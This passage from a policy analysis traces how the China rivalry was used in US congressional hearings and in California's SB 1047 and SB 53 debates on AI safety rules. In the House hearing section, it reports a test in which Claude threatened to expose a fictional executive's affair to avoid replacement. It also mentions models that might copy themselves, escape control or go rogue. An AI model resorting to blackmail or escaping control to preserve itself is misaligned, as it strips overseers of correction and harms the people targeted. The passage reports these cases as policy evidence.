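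Congress, with 535 voting members, is too small for the full design, although its staff could take part. Most participants in any legislature would already have heard the China argument, so the experiment would measure the effect of hearing it again, which may be smaller than the effect of first hearing it. The researchers should therefore record each legislator's position on audits, and any earlier statements about China, before sending out the summaries.

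## Testimony to Congress, 2023 to 2026

Without such an experiment, hearing transcripts are the best evidence of how legislators respond to the China argument. Committee chairs choose the subject and most of the witnesses, so the testimony partly reflects what the chair wanted to hear. But members also have to answer witnesses on the spot, and some witnesses testify more than once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the Senate in May 2023 and May 2025, and his requests changed a great deal between the two hearings.

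### Altman asks for a licence

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. He said that government intervention would be critical as models became more powerful. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the witnesses for two or three specific reforms. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records Altman's three:

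- A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
- A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a check on whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control.
- Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards.

These safety requirements are strict, because a company that lost its licence could not legally continue the work. When Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked which models the law should cover, Altman said computing power would be the easiest threshold, but he would prefer one based on dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. Dick Durbin, the Democratic chairman of the full committee, could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. But Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted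 rules for particular uses of AI instead.

Altman also brought up China when Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont who favoured a new agency, asked about the perils of having one. Altman replied that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He added that the rules might crush start-ups and open-source projects, and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He still wanted the agency, but treated China as a reason to design it carefully.

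The senators' remarks about China did not closely follow party lines. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, compared AI to nuclear power, wanted a licensing agency, and told Altman that no international body would get the problem right without dealing with China. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, mentioned China only in passing and preferred to let people sue AI companies. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values.

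Blumenthal came closest to citing a foreign rival as a reason not to regulate AI. After Hawley asked the witnesses about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, Blumenthal objected that the country had "adversaries that are moving ahead". But he opposed only a halt and supported "safeguards and protections". He had opened the hearing by saying that companies should be required to test their systems and disclose known risks.

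### Altman returns

Two years later Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz. According to the committee's notice, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), the hearing's purpose was to examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation and secure American dominance.

Cruz opened by saying that America had to beat China, but his evidence about regulation came from Europe. He said that the American and European economies had been almost the same size in 1993 and that America's was now more than 50 per cent larger (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, transcript, 2025). He credited technology and shale energy with nearly all of the difference, and blamed regulation for Europe's small share of AI start-up funding. The comparison is weak support for his conclusion, since AI rules had nothing to do with shale.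 It also leaves out China's own rules, which matter to whether regulation would put America behind China.

Cruz attacked President Biden's AI order for laying the groundwork for audits, risk assessments and certifications, and complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. Altman's 2023 testimony fitted that description well. In his opening remarks, Altman put aside his script, said that Cruz had inspired him, talked about growing up with a computer in St Louis during the internet boom, and said that he did not want to live in Europe either. He did not defend his old position in those remarks.

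| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A new agency with power to revoke licences | Absent from his opening remarks and written statement |
| Safety standards | Tests that a model must pass before release | Federal standards "can be helpful" but are not needed |
| China | A reason to avoid slowing American industry too much | The authoritarian alternative that American-led AI must defeat |
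| Main request | Licences, tests and independent audits | Investment in chips, data centres and energy |

Altman's written statement still said that human-level AI would not reach its full potential unless it was safe, and that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly. But he now treated safety as a company practice rather than something the law should require. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, reported that he warned that ill-considered rules could slow the American effort. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described the hearing as a notable shift for Altman and some other industry leaders, who urged a hands-off approach.

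Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to beat China, but she argued that the United States had to set standards quickly or face another Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment Washington later wanted removed from networks. She complained that seven bills approved by the committee the year before had stalled, including one on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical measurement. When she asked each witness whether the country needed NIST standards, the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave and the president of Microsoft said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025). Two years earlier, he had listed safety standards among the three things he most wanted from Congress.

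### Why his position changed

The setting explains part of the contrast. In 2023 senators asked Altman to help them write rules, while in 2025 the chairman had called a hearing about removing barriers. But Cantwell's question at the 2025 hearing gave Altman an easy chance to support standards, and three other witnesses did support them.

Politics had also changed. President Trump had repealed Biden's order, and in January 2025 Altman joined him to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure. A project of that size gave Altman strong reasons to stay on good terms with the administration.

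OpenAI also had more to lose from a licensing system in 2025 than in 2023. In May 2023 Altman told Hawley that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. Asking for licences that no agency yet existed to issue carried little risk for the company. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur who testified beside Altman, warned that heavy rules could help large companies by keeping out small ones, though Altman's wish to spare smaller developers is some evidence that this was not his motive. By May 2025 more than 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and OpenAI was building what Altman called the world's largest AI training facility in Abilene, Texas. A delayed licence could by then have left very expensive machines idle.

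In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems at a much lower reported cost. This made it more plausible that a short delay could end America's lead.

The timing can't separate these explanations, because DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office, and Altman appeared with him to announce Stargate the next day. But OpenAI had already opposed California's main AI safety bill in August 2024, before Trump's return and R1, saying that it preferred federal rules. In 2023, Altman had also made the China argument himself and still asked for licences. The company's interests and the new politics in Washington probably explain more of the change than the rival does, although DeepSeek may have made the argument more persuasive to him and to others.

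The two hearings are much weaker evidence of whether any senator changed position. Different committees held them, and the transcripts list only one senator, Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, as present at both. Cruz had been warning about China since 2016.

### AI nationalism in the Senate hearings

Altman's first appearance opened six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, by Rachel Leach, analyzes all six, in which 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages by theme. Three beliefs recurred among industry witnesses and senators: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are advancing the country's values and interests by building it. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism".

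One version of the China argument uses China as a warning about regulation itself. Rijul Gupta, a witness and the chief executive of DeepMedia, cautioned senators against adopting China's "state-driven" approach, citing Anu Bradford's distinction between that model, Europe's rights-driven one and America's market-driven one. He worried that regulation would make the United States more like China, while the usual argument for blocking rules, as Altman made it, was that they would help China overtake the United States. Gupta still thought that "something needs to be done". None of the senators whom Leach quotes gave the same warning.

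In this part of the analysis, Leach focuses mainly on Senator Coons. Leach presents his remark about Chinese AI and the Communist Party's values as an example of senators taking up the link between unfettered development and American values. But the full exchange shows that Coons wanted more regulation as well as AI that reflected democratic values. Just before the remark, he had said that Congress should not wait as long to regulate AI as it had with social media. He asked whether the European Union's approach was the right one to follow, and when Montgomery said that existing agencies could do the job, he objected that they lacked money and legal powers.

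Blumenthal's case is similar. Leach quotes his prediction that AI development would not pause as evidence that he thought AI was inevitable and would not consider slowing it. This is a fair reading of his view of a pause, but it omits his support for compulsory testing, which could delay a release even if that was not its purpose.

Leach gives representative quotations, not counts, so the analysis can't show how often senators used the nationalist theme or whether they used it more after industry witnesses did. Leach also describes the witnesses inconsistently, counting industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants but listing 21 people in the appendix, only eight of them solely in the technology industry. The analysis is good evidence that the theme was present but weaker evidence that industry introduced it. Senator Coons shared the theme without accepting the industry's conclusion.

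### Beall's two races

In these hearings, the fullest use of China as an argument for AI safety rules came from the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The committee met on 25 June 2025 to discuss why American AI must lead, and its chairman, the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, spoke of a new Cold War. But much of the discussion concerned dangers that would remain even if the United States won.

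Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the House Select Committee on the CCP that the United States was in two races with China. The first was a familiar great-power contest for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage. The second was towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Beall described this race as "humanity against time" because the builders might lose control of what they built. He wanted different policies for each race (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

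For the first race, he wanted to protect American technology from theft and smuggling and promote it through "deregulation and acceleration". For the second, he asked Congress to set up a classified programme to test models for weaponisation and loss of control. If uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, he also wanted a narrow dialogue with Beijing about safeguards that each side could verify.

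A common objection to safety rules is that China will build the dangerous system first. This treats every American delay as China's gain, which fits Beall's first race but not his second. Both countries lose if a superintelligent system escapes control, as Rendall and colleagues also argue. Someone can therefore accept everything Cruz said about competition and still have a reason to slow down at the most dangerous point. But both races use the same companies, chips and models, so a rule written for the second would also affect the first. Beall did not explain how Congress should choose when the two conflict.

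The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control. He then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate human-level AI and would use it to surveil and suppress Americans. These are different dangers, because the Chinese government could use an AI system for surveillance only if it controlled that system, and a rogue system is under no one's control. Krishnamoorthi concluded that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe", which addressed the danger of rogue AI more directly than that of Chinese surveillance.

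Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that winning the AI race with China was necessary but not sufficient. He described an experiment in which his company's model, Claude, threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced, and said that models from every major developer behaved similarly in tests. He argued that American companies could manage such risks at home but that nobody could manage them in China. He also said that the clearest sign of intervention in the Chinese systems Anthropic had studied was the effort to make them follow party doctrine.

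Several Republicans took these risks seriously. Neal Dunn of Florida asked Clark whether he should worry about a computer turning on him, and did not feel much better after the answer. Nathaniel Moran of Texas began by saying that America would win if the government got out of innovators' way, then asked what red line China must not cross. Beall placed it at AI that can build its own successors, whoever owns it, and said that the government had to be involved in testing at that point. Moran "absolutely" agreed. No other member came as close to accepting a safety measure because of what a witness said, though Moran did not have to vote on it, and he finished by repeating that the country had to win.

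### The blocking use in the same room

Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, said that safety and speed seemed to be conflicting values and asked how much getting safety right might hurt America's chances. Clark replied that there was no trade-off so far, arguing that airbags and seat belts had helped to sell cars and that safer AI would help American companies sell abroad. "I want to believe you are right," Johnson said. He then asked Thomas Mahnken, the head of a defence think tank, a similar question.

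Mahnken said that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. He also suspected that no parallel conversation about the risks was happening in China. Baidu's wait for approval of ERNIE Bot suggests that Chinese regulators do hold up products, though mainly over political content. But Mahnken also told Dunn that both letting the free market rule and overregulating would be mistakes in dealing with China.

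Darin LaHood, a Republican from Illinois, cited the contest when he raised the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress was debating that week. Beall agreed that thousands of state bills would slow American companies down, but he preferred national safety rules combined with preemption. He pointed to nuclear power, where he believed lax oversight had contributed to an accident and then to an overreaction that eliminated much of the country's industry. Clark also wanted a federal framework and said states should keep the option to act if there wasn't one.

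The most revealing exchange about safety requirements came near the end and hardly involved China. Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, asked Clark whether some high-risk AI should face mandatory third-party checks. Clark said it was "too early" and that experts should first agree on the tests, ideally within a year. He had just told the committee that transformative AI might arrive in about 18 months. It is sensible to want good tests before making them compulsory, but Clark's company, which had come to Congress to warn about loss of control, would not yet endorse the kind of requirement Altman had proposed in 2023.

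Beall did not request such a duty either, since a classified government testing programme need not require any company to submit a model or withhold one that fails. The witnesses used the rivalry to support safety work, but mostly work that the government would do or pay for.

At an earlier House hearing, in April 2025, a Science subcommittee examined DeepSeek, and the Chinese company's progress became an argument for light-touch rules. For legislators who think DeepSeek succeeded by moving fast with few restraints, the answer is to free American developers. In June, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi attributed its success partly to American models and chips, an explanation that instead supports security and export controls. Neither explanation settles whether American developers should have to test their own models.

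### Which bills followed

The 2023 Senate hearing led to proposals close to what its participants had discussed. Hawley had said it would be easy for Congress to declare that Section 230, the law shielding websites from liability for users' posts, does not cover generative AI. He and Blumenthal introduced a bill to do that in June 2023. In September they published a framework for AI legislation, though not a bill. It included a licensing body, much as Altman and Graham had wanted.

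Cruz promised legislation to create a regulatory sandbox in his opening statement at the May 2025 Senate hearing. The bill he introduced that September would let AI companies apply for temporary relief from federal rules. It followed from the case he made at the hearing, but the testimony can't have given him the idea, because he announced it before any witness spoke.

Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models, on the day of their June hearing. Moolenaar also promoted his existing bill to track exported chips. Neither measure would require an American developer to make a frontier model safer. Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act might have done so, by requiring human-level AI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He was still working on it and named no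 Republican partner. The committee's leaders quickly agreed to keep Chinese products out of government, which is much easier than agreeing on what American companies must do.

Counting bills understates the influence of invoking a rival to block rules. Supporters of a safety requirement have to pass a law, but those who want light-touch federal rules can often get them if Congress does nothing. The April hearing could therefore have achieved its purpose without producing any legislation. Opponents of regulation needed Congress to act only once states started to write their own rules, which is why LaHood was asking about a moratorium.

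### When everyone wants to beat China

Seven months after the June hearing, Representative Blake Moore complained that talk of beating China had become commonplace. The June transcript already contained many examples. Krishnamoorthi cited competition with China to defend foreign-born researchers and federal science funding. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from New York, cited it to defend tax credits for clean energy, and Shontel Brown, a Democrat from Ohio, cited it to call for worker training. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, cited it to oppose cuts to NIST. Republicans cited it to argue for chip tracking, a national AI strategy and fewer obstacles to innovation.

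People attach the same phrase to so many policies that it is a poor guide to how a speaker will vote on a safety bill. It probably changes few minds, since supporters and opponents can both use it, but it can still limit what people feel able to propose. Before suggesting talks with Beijing about superintelligence, Beall assured the committee that he was not proposing "Facebook friend requests" and that America would keep competing vigorously. A witness with no plan to beat China might have struggled to be heard at all.

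Moore's worry that such talk was replacing a strategy is the more serious one, because members disagreed about what winning meant. Torres thought the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. Mahnken described a competition lasting years or decades, in which the United States had to sustain its advantage. A delay of a few months for compulsory testing could decide the race Torres described, but it would matter much less in Mahnken's longer competition unless such delays accumulated.

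## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

While Congress was still holding hearings, California's legislature voted to require safety precautions for frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Opponents warned that it would help China. Both chambers passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

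### What the bill required

The bill covered a model if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it, at a cost of more than $100 million. No such model was known to exist in June 2024, according to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of that month's version by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill also covered companies that further trained, or fine-tuned, one of these models using at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

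Wiener's aim was to prevent "critical harms". In the June version these included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included comparable harm from a model acting on its own. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) sets out the final version, in which developers had four main duties:

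- Before training, they had to write a safety and security protocol and make sure they could shut the model down completely.
- They could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.
- From 2026, they had to hire an outside auditor every year.
- They had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general and submit a statement of compliance.

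Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. The bill included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups.

SB 1047 was milder than the system Sam Altman had requested from the US Senate in May 2023 because it would not have required developers to get a licence. Developers would have judged the risks themselves, and the attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules. The June version capped fines at 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

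### How Wiener amended it

The state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 in May. Wiener made his largest concessions in August, several at Anthropic's suggestion. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that he removed the threat of perjury charges for developers who wrongly certified a model as safe and gave up a planned new agency. The attorney general could now sue only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model was exempt.

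The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

These amendments answered complaints about criminal liability, powerful regulators and the burden on small developers. None of them made a duty depend on what China did. The June version would have required a certificate from an accredited auditor before release, starting in 2028, while the final version required only a yearly audit. Dropping the certificate removed a possible wait before release, which a legislator worried about losing a race might want, but the August amendments also moved the first audits two years earlier.

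### China in the campaign against the bill

The start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned hard against the bill. On 1 July, Wiener complained to both about their letters, podcasts, social media posts and website in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). Two weeks later, Fortune (2024) reported opponents' claims that the bill was vague and would entrench a few rich companies, stifle start-ups and open-source developers, and "let China take the lead". The Nation (2024) listed the warning about China alongside a claim that founders could go to jail for innocent paperwork mistakes, and accused some technology leaders of misleading the public.

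Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied to Wiener on 2 August with a 14-page letter that mentioned China twice. Near the beginning, the firm wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models, and that this made it the worst time to add burdens. The firm didn't estimate how long the bill would delay an American model, so readers could not judge whether the delay would make the country lose its lead.

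The firm mentioned China again when it warned that California could lose developers to other states and countries. But its examples were Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved their headquarters or built large sites in places such as Texas and North Carolina, and Apple and Meta, which were withholding AI products from the European Union. It named no company that had gone to China, which has binding AI rules of its own. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would take jobs from California but would not reduce the American lead.

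Most of the letter concerned start-ups, in which Andreessen Horowitz had a large stake, having invested in nearly 100 AI companies. Some of its objections were reasonable, including the one about perjury, which Wiener later addressed. Others were weaker, such as the claim that the bill would soon cover many developers. As evidence, the firm counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning an already covered model, and a new model had to pass 10^26. The firm also cited an estimate that the computing power used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer using 3 × 10^25 operations would reach 10^26 in about ten months, although the $100 million minimum would still exclude cheaper models.

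Trade associations made the security argument more generally. SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), a letter to Newsom from software and consumer technology groups, said the bill would undermine innovation, hurt California's economy and "weaken U.S. national security". CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, warned of a risk to American competitiveness as countries and companies competed over AI.

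Another coalition asked for a veto without mentioning China, using Europe as its foreign example instead. NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups, including the Bay Area Council and the R Street Institute, argued that European technology policy had repeatedly chilled innovation and that some of the bill's requirements went further than the EU's AI Act. Ted Cruz made a similar case against AI rules in the US Senate the following May. The claim is that regulation hurts the place that adopts it, which can persuade a state legislator who doesn't care which country leads in AI.

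### The dispute over open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights so that anyone can download, change and run it. People in the debate usually called such models "open source". Meta's Llama was the best-known American example. Many smaller companies built products on open-weight models they could not have afforded to train.

Opponents feared that the bill would hold developers responsible for whatever other people did with a published model. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, compared this to telling people never to produce raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them. Surman told Roll Call that Mozilla did want AI regulation (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). In an earlier coalition letter, the R Street Institute and others argued that limiting access to future open models could also set back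 safety research, which depends on studying them.

The shutdown requirement was especially contentious. If a developer had to be able to turn off every copy of its model, it could hardly publish the weights, and no business would want to rely on a copy that could stop working. Andreessen Horowitz insisted that the requirement applied to covered models whether or not the developer still controlled them. The June definitions make that reading doubtful, because they treated even an unmodified copy as a "derivative" and required developers to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled. Wiener nevertheless clarified that the duty covered only models in a developer's possession, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). He also said that developers would not be responsible for an open model once someone had changed it into what was effectively a different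 one.

The amendments did not remove the objection entirely. A developer still had to take reasonable care before release, and could not recall a published model if someone later found a dangerous use for it. As open models became more capable, cautious developers would be more likely to keep their weights private.

Legislators who wanted to protect an American lead over China had reasons both to encourage the open release of models and to restrict it. If American companies stopped publishing models, developers elsewhere might build on Chinese ones instead. But a Chinese laboratory can download an American open-weight model without stealing it. No one could therefore have inferred which policy a legislator preferred just from knowing that he or she feared China.

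### What Democrats in Congress wrote

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she argued that the science of AI safety was at an early stage and that there were no standard tests yet to show whether a model could cause a critical harm. She also thought the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She added that it might discourage the release of open models and drive companies elsewhere. She was concerned for "U.S. competitiveness in AI, especially in California", but did not mention China.

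Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom on 15 August. They acknowledged that it was unusual for members of Congress to comment on a state bill. In the passages that Roll Call and Government Technology quote, they objected that test methods were immature, that the bill focused on extreme risks and that it was difficult to control what users did with a model. They saw "unnecessary risks for California's economy" and little benefit to public safety.

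Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly. They praised the latest amendments but still wanted the legislature to reject the bill, again mainly because the tests were underdeveloped. They argued that a ban on releasing open models in California would achieve little because someone in another state could put the same models on the internet. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Both had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against preemption, but they believed Congress should lead on this subject.

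The letter mentioned China only near the end. It said that America's lead was "by no means guaranteed" and that legislators should take great care not to damage innovation. These two sentences supported a case the letter had already made on other grounds.

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, also opposed the bill. One of the bill's sponsors said her statement largely repeated the eight Democrats' points. In later remarks quoted by KQED, she called California the birthplace of AI and described the bill as well-intentioned but "ill-informed." *Politico* had reported a possible personal motive, because Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi said her position had nothing to do with elections.

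Industry groups soon cited these Democrats. NetChoice quoted the eight members' letter, CCIA listed their names, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce mentioned Lofgren and Khanna in its letter to Newsom. Opposition from eight Democrats in Congress was probably more useful to a Democratic governor than another warning from a trade association.

### The supporters' reply

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored the bill. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

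In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied to the members of Congress on behalf of Encode Justice. He pointed out that leading developers had already promised the White House that they would test their models. He denied that the bill required them to follow NIST guidance, and added that the agency had published relevant guidance in July. This was a good answer to the claim that testing was impossible. It was less convincing on whether the tests were reliable enough to justify legal penalties, since a company can keep a voluntary promise without having to prove in court that its method was sound.

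Gandhi replied that companies could not avoid the bill by moving their headquarters, because it applied to anyone doing business in California. To avoid it, a developer would have to give up customers in what was then the world's fifth-largest economy. Andreessen Horowitz maintained that developers could escape the bill's burdens by leaving the state. If Gandhi was right, companies had much less reason to move, but the bill would also have had a wider effect on American developers.

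Wiener argued that innovation and safety were complementary, and that California had to act because Congress had passed almost no major technology laws. Gandhi made the same point about Congress and told the eight members to write a federal law if they wanted one. Neither Gandhi nor the eight members could offer Newsom a national safety requirement to rely on in place of the state bill.

In his reply, Gandhi defended the bill as a public safety measure and did not discuss China, although parts of the bill would have helped him respond on that point. The bill would have required developers to protect their models against unauthorised access and, in the June version, to report the theft of weights within 72 hours. Its rules for computing clusters could have helped the state notice foreign customers training powerful models. A supporter could have presented these provisions as protection against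 Chinese espionage, as Anthropic and others later did with security measures.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) named no foreign rival in his veto message. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. The bill also applied strict standards to large models doing basic tasks, regardless of whether they were used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

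Newsom mentioned economic interests more briefly. California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he did not want to curtail innovation that served the public good. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He also said that California had a role in regulating AI's implications for national security, and that a state-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act.

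Newsom's reasoning is odd if his real fear was losing a race with China, because a law that covered small models as well as large ones would have affected more American developers. Removing strict duties for basic uses, as he wanted, would have spared some of them, but he argued for rules based on risk and did not mention how quickly a rival was catching up.

| Document | Foreign rival | Test methods | Open models | Companies leaving | Federal rules |
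|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | China, twice | Auditors lack standard measures | Bill favours closed models | To other states or countries | Bill exceeds the state's powers |
| Lofgren, in House Science Committee Democrats, 7 August | None | Main objection | Developers would stop releasing them | A real risk | No preference stated |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | China, near the end | Main objection | Important for safety and competition | Open-source work could move | Preferred |
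| NetChoice and others, August | None; Europe as a warning | Outcomes hard to certify | Developers cannot control users | Not raised | No preference stated |
| Newsom, 29 September | None | Rules need better evidence | Not raised | Not raised | State may act alone |

Reactions to the veto followed the same pattern. Lofgren and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, both praised it without mentioning China. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren repeated that rules should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should write them. Andreessen thanked Newsom for choosing economic growth and "freedom to compute".

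### Whether China affected the outcome

The China argument did not stop the legislature from passing the bill, though opposition in the Senate grew from one vote in May to nine in August. At least one of the nine must have voted for the bill in May, but the totals don't show who changed sides or why. By August, senators had heard many other objections and were voting on a different text.

Industry groups had told Newsom in writing that the bill would weaken national security, but he left that argument out of his veto message. Someone may still have persuaded him with it in private, though the message does not support that idea. He had easier explanations for a veto. Some of the state's most important companies opposed the bill, prominent members of his own party had asked him to veto it, and he could point to more than a dozen other AI bills he had just signed as proof that he was willing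 to regulate.

Lofgren's letters are better evidence because they show the order in which she gave her reasons. She opposed the bill on 7 August without mentioning China, and she and Eshoo added China on 19 August, after Wiener had made concessions. The rivalry may have strengthened her opposition, but it probably didn't cause it. She, Eshoo and Khanna also represented Silicon Valley, whose companies and investors had a direct interest in the result. Khanna's opposition may have been specific to this bill, since he showed interest in mandatory third-party checks at the June 2025 House hearing.

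In their public campaign, the bill's opponents mostly used China as a slogan, added to a longer list of complaints. In their more detailed letters, references to China were usually about economic competitiveness, so Andreessen Horowitz could mention China and other American states in the same sentence. There is no good evidence that these references caused the veto. Newsom signed a lighter successor, SB 53, in 2025, even though the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model by then.

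However, the result may be weak evidence about Congress. A governor can worry about losing companies to Texas, and opponents of a state bill can appeal to that worry without mentioning China. A national law would apply in Texas too, so its opponents have more reason to talk about a foreign rival.

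## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which became law

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed another frontier-model bill by Scott Wiener, SB 53. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. DeepSeek had released R1 between the veto and these signings, so if fear of China had defeated SB 1047, the sponsors of these bills should have had a harder time in 2025 than Wiener had in 2024.

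### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier models. Its report, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage serious risks and the government checks those disclosures.

In the spring, SB 53 contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster carried over from SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to that version, and the state Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. Wiener added duties for developers in July, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, so the unanimous vote is not evidence that senators supported those duties.

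The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set them out in its analysis of the final text:

- They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights, and they must follow it.
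- With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments.
- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers below the revenue threshold publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. Every covered developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

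The law lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable and sets no standard that a model has to meet. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own published rules or misleading the public about them.

### How the bill shrank

Wiener made most of his concessions on 5 September, after negotiating with companies and with Newsom's administration. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

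| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 before September | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Main size test, besides computing power | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of training cost, then 30 per cent | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

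Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train could have led to a fine of $100 million. SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million.

Wiener also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. Companies would send assessments of models used only internally to the state in confidence instead of publishing them. That change could reflect a fear of foreign spies, but it protects trade secrets from American competitors just as well. None of the amendments made a duty depend on what China did. Removing the audits could not have sped up any model's release for years, because the first audits were not due until 2030.

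The Assembly passed the final version of SB 53 by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The equivalent votes on SB 1047, a far stricter bill, were 48 to 16 and 30 to 9. The number of votes against fell by more than half in the Assembly but barely changed in the Senate.

### China in the fight over SB 53

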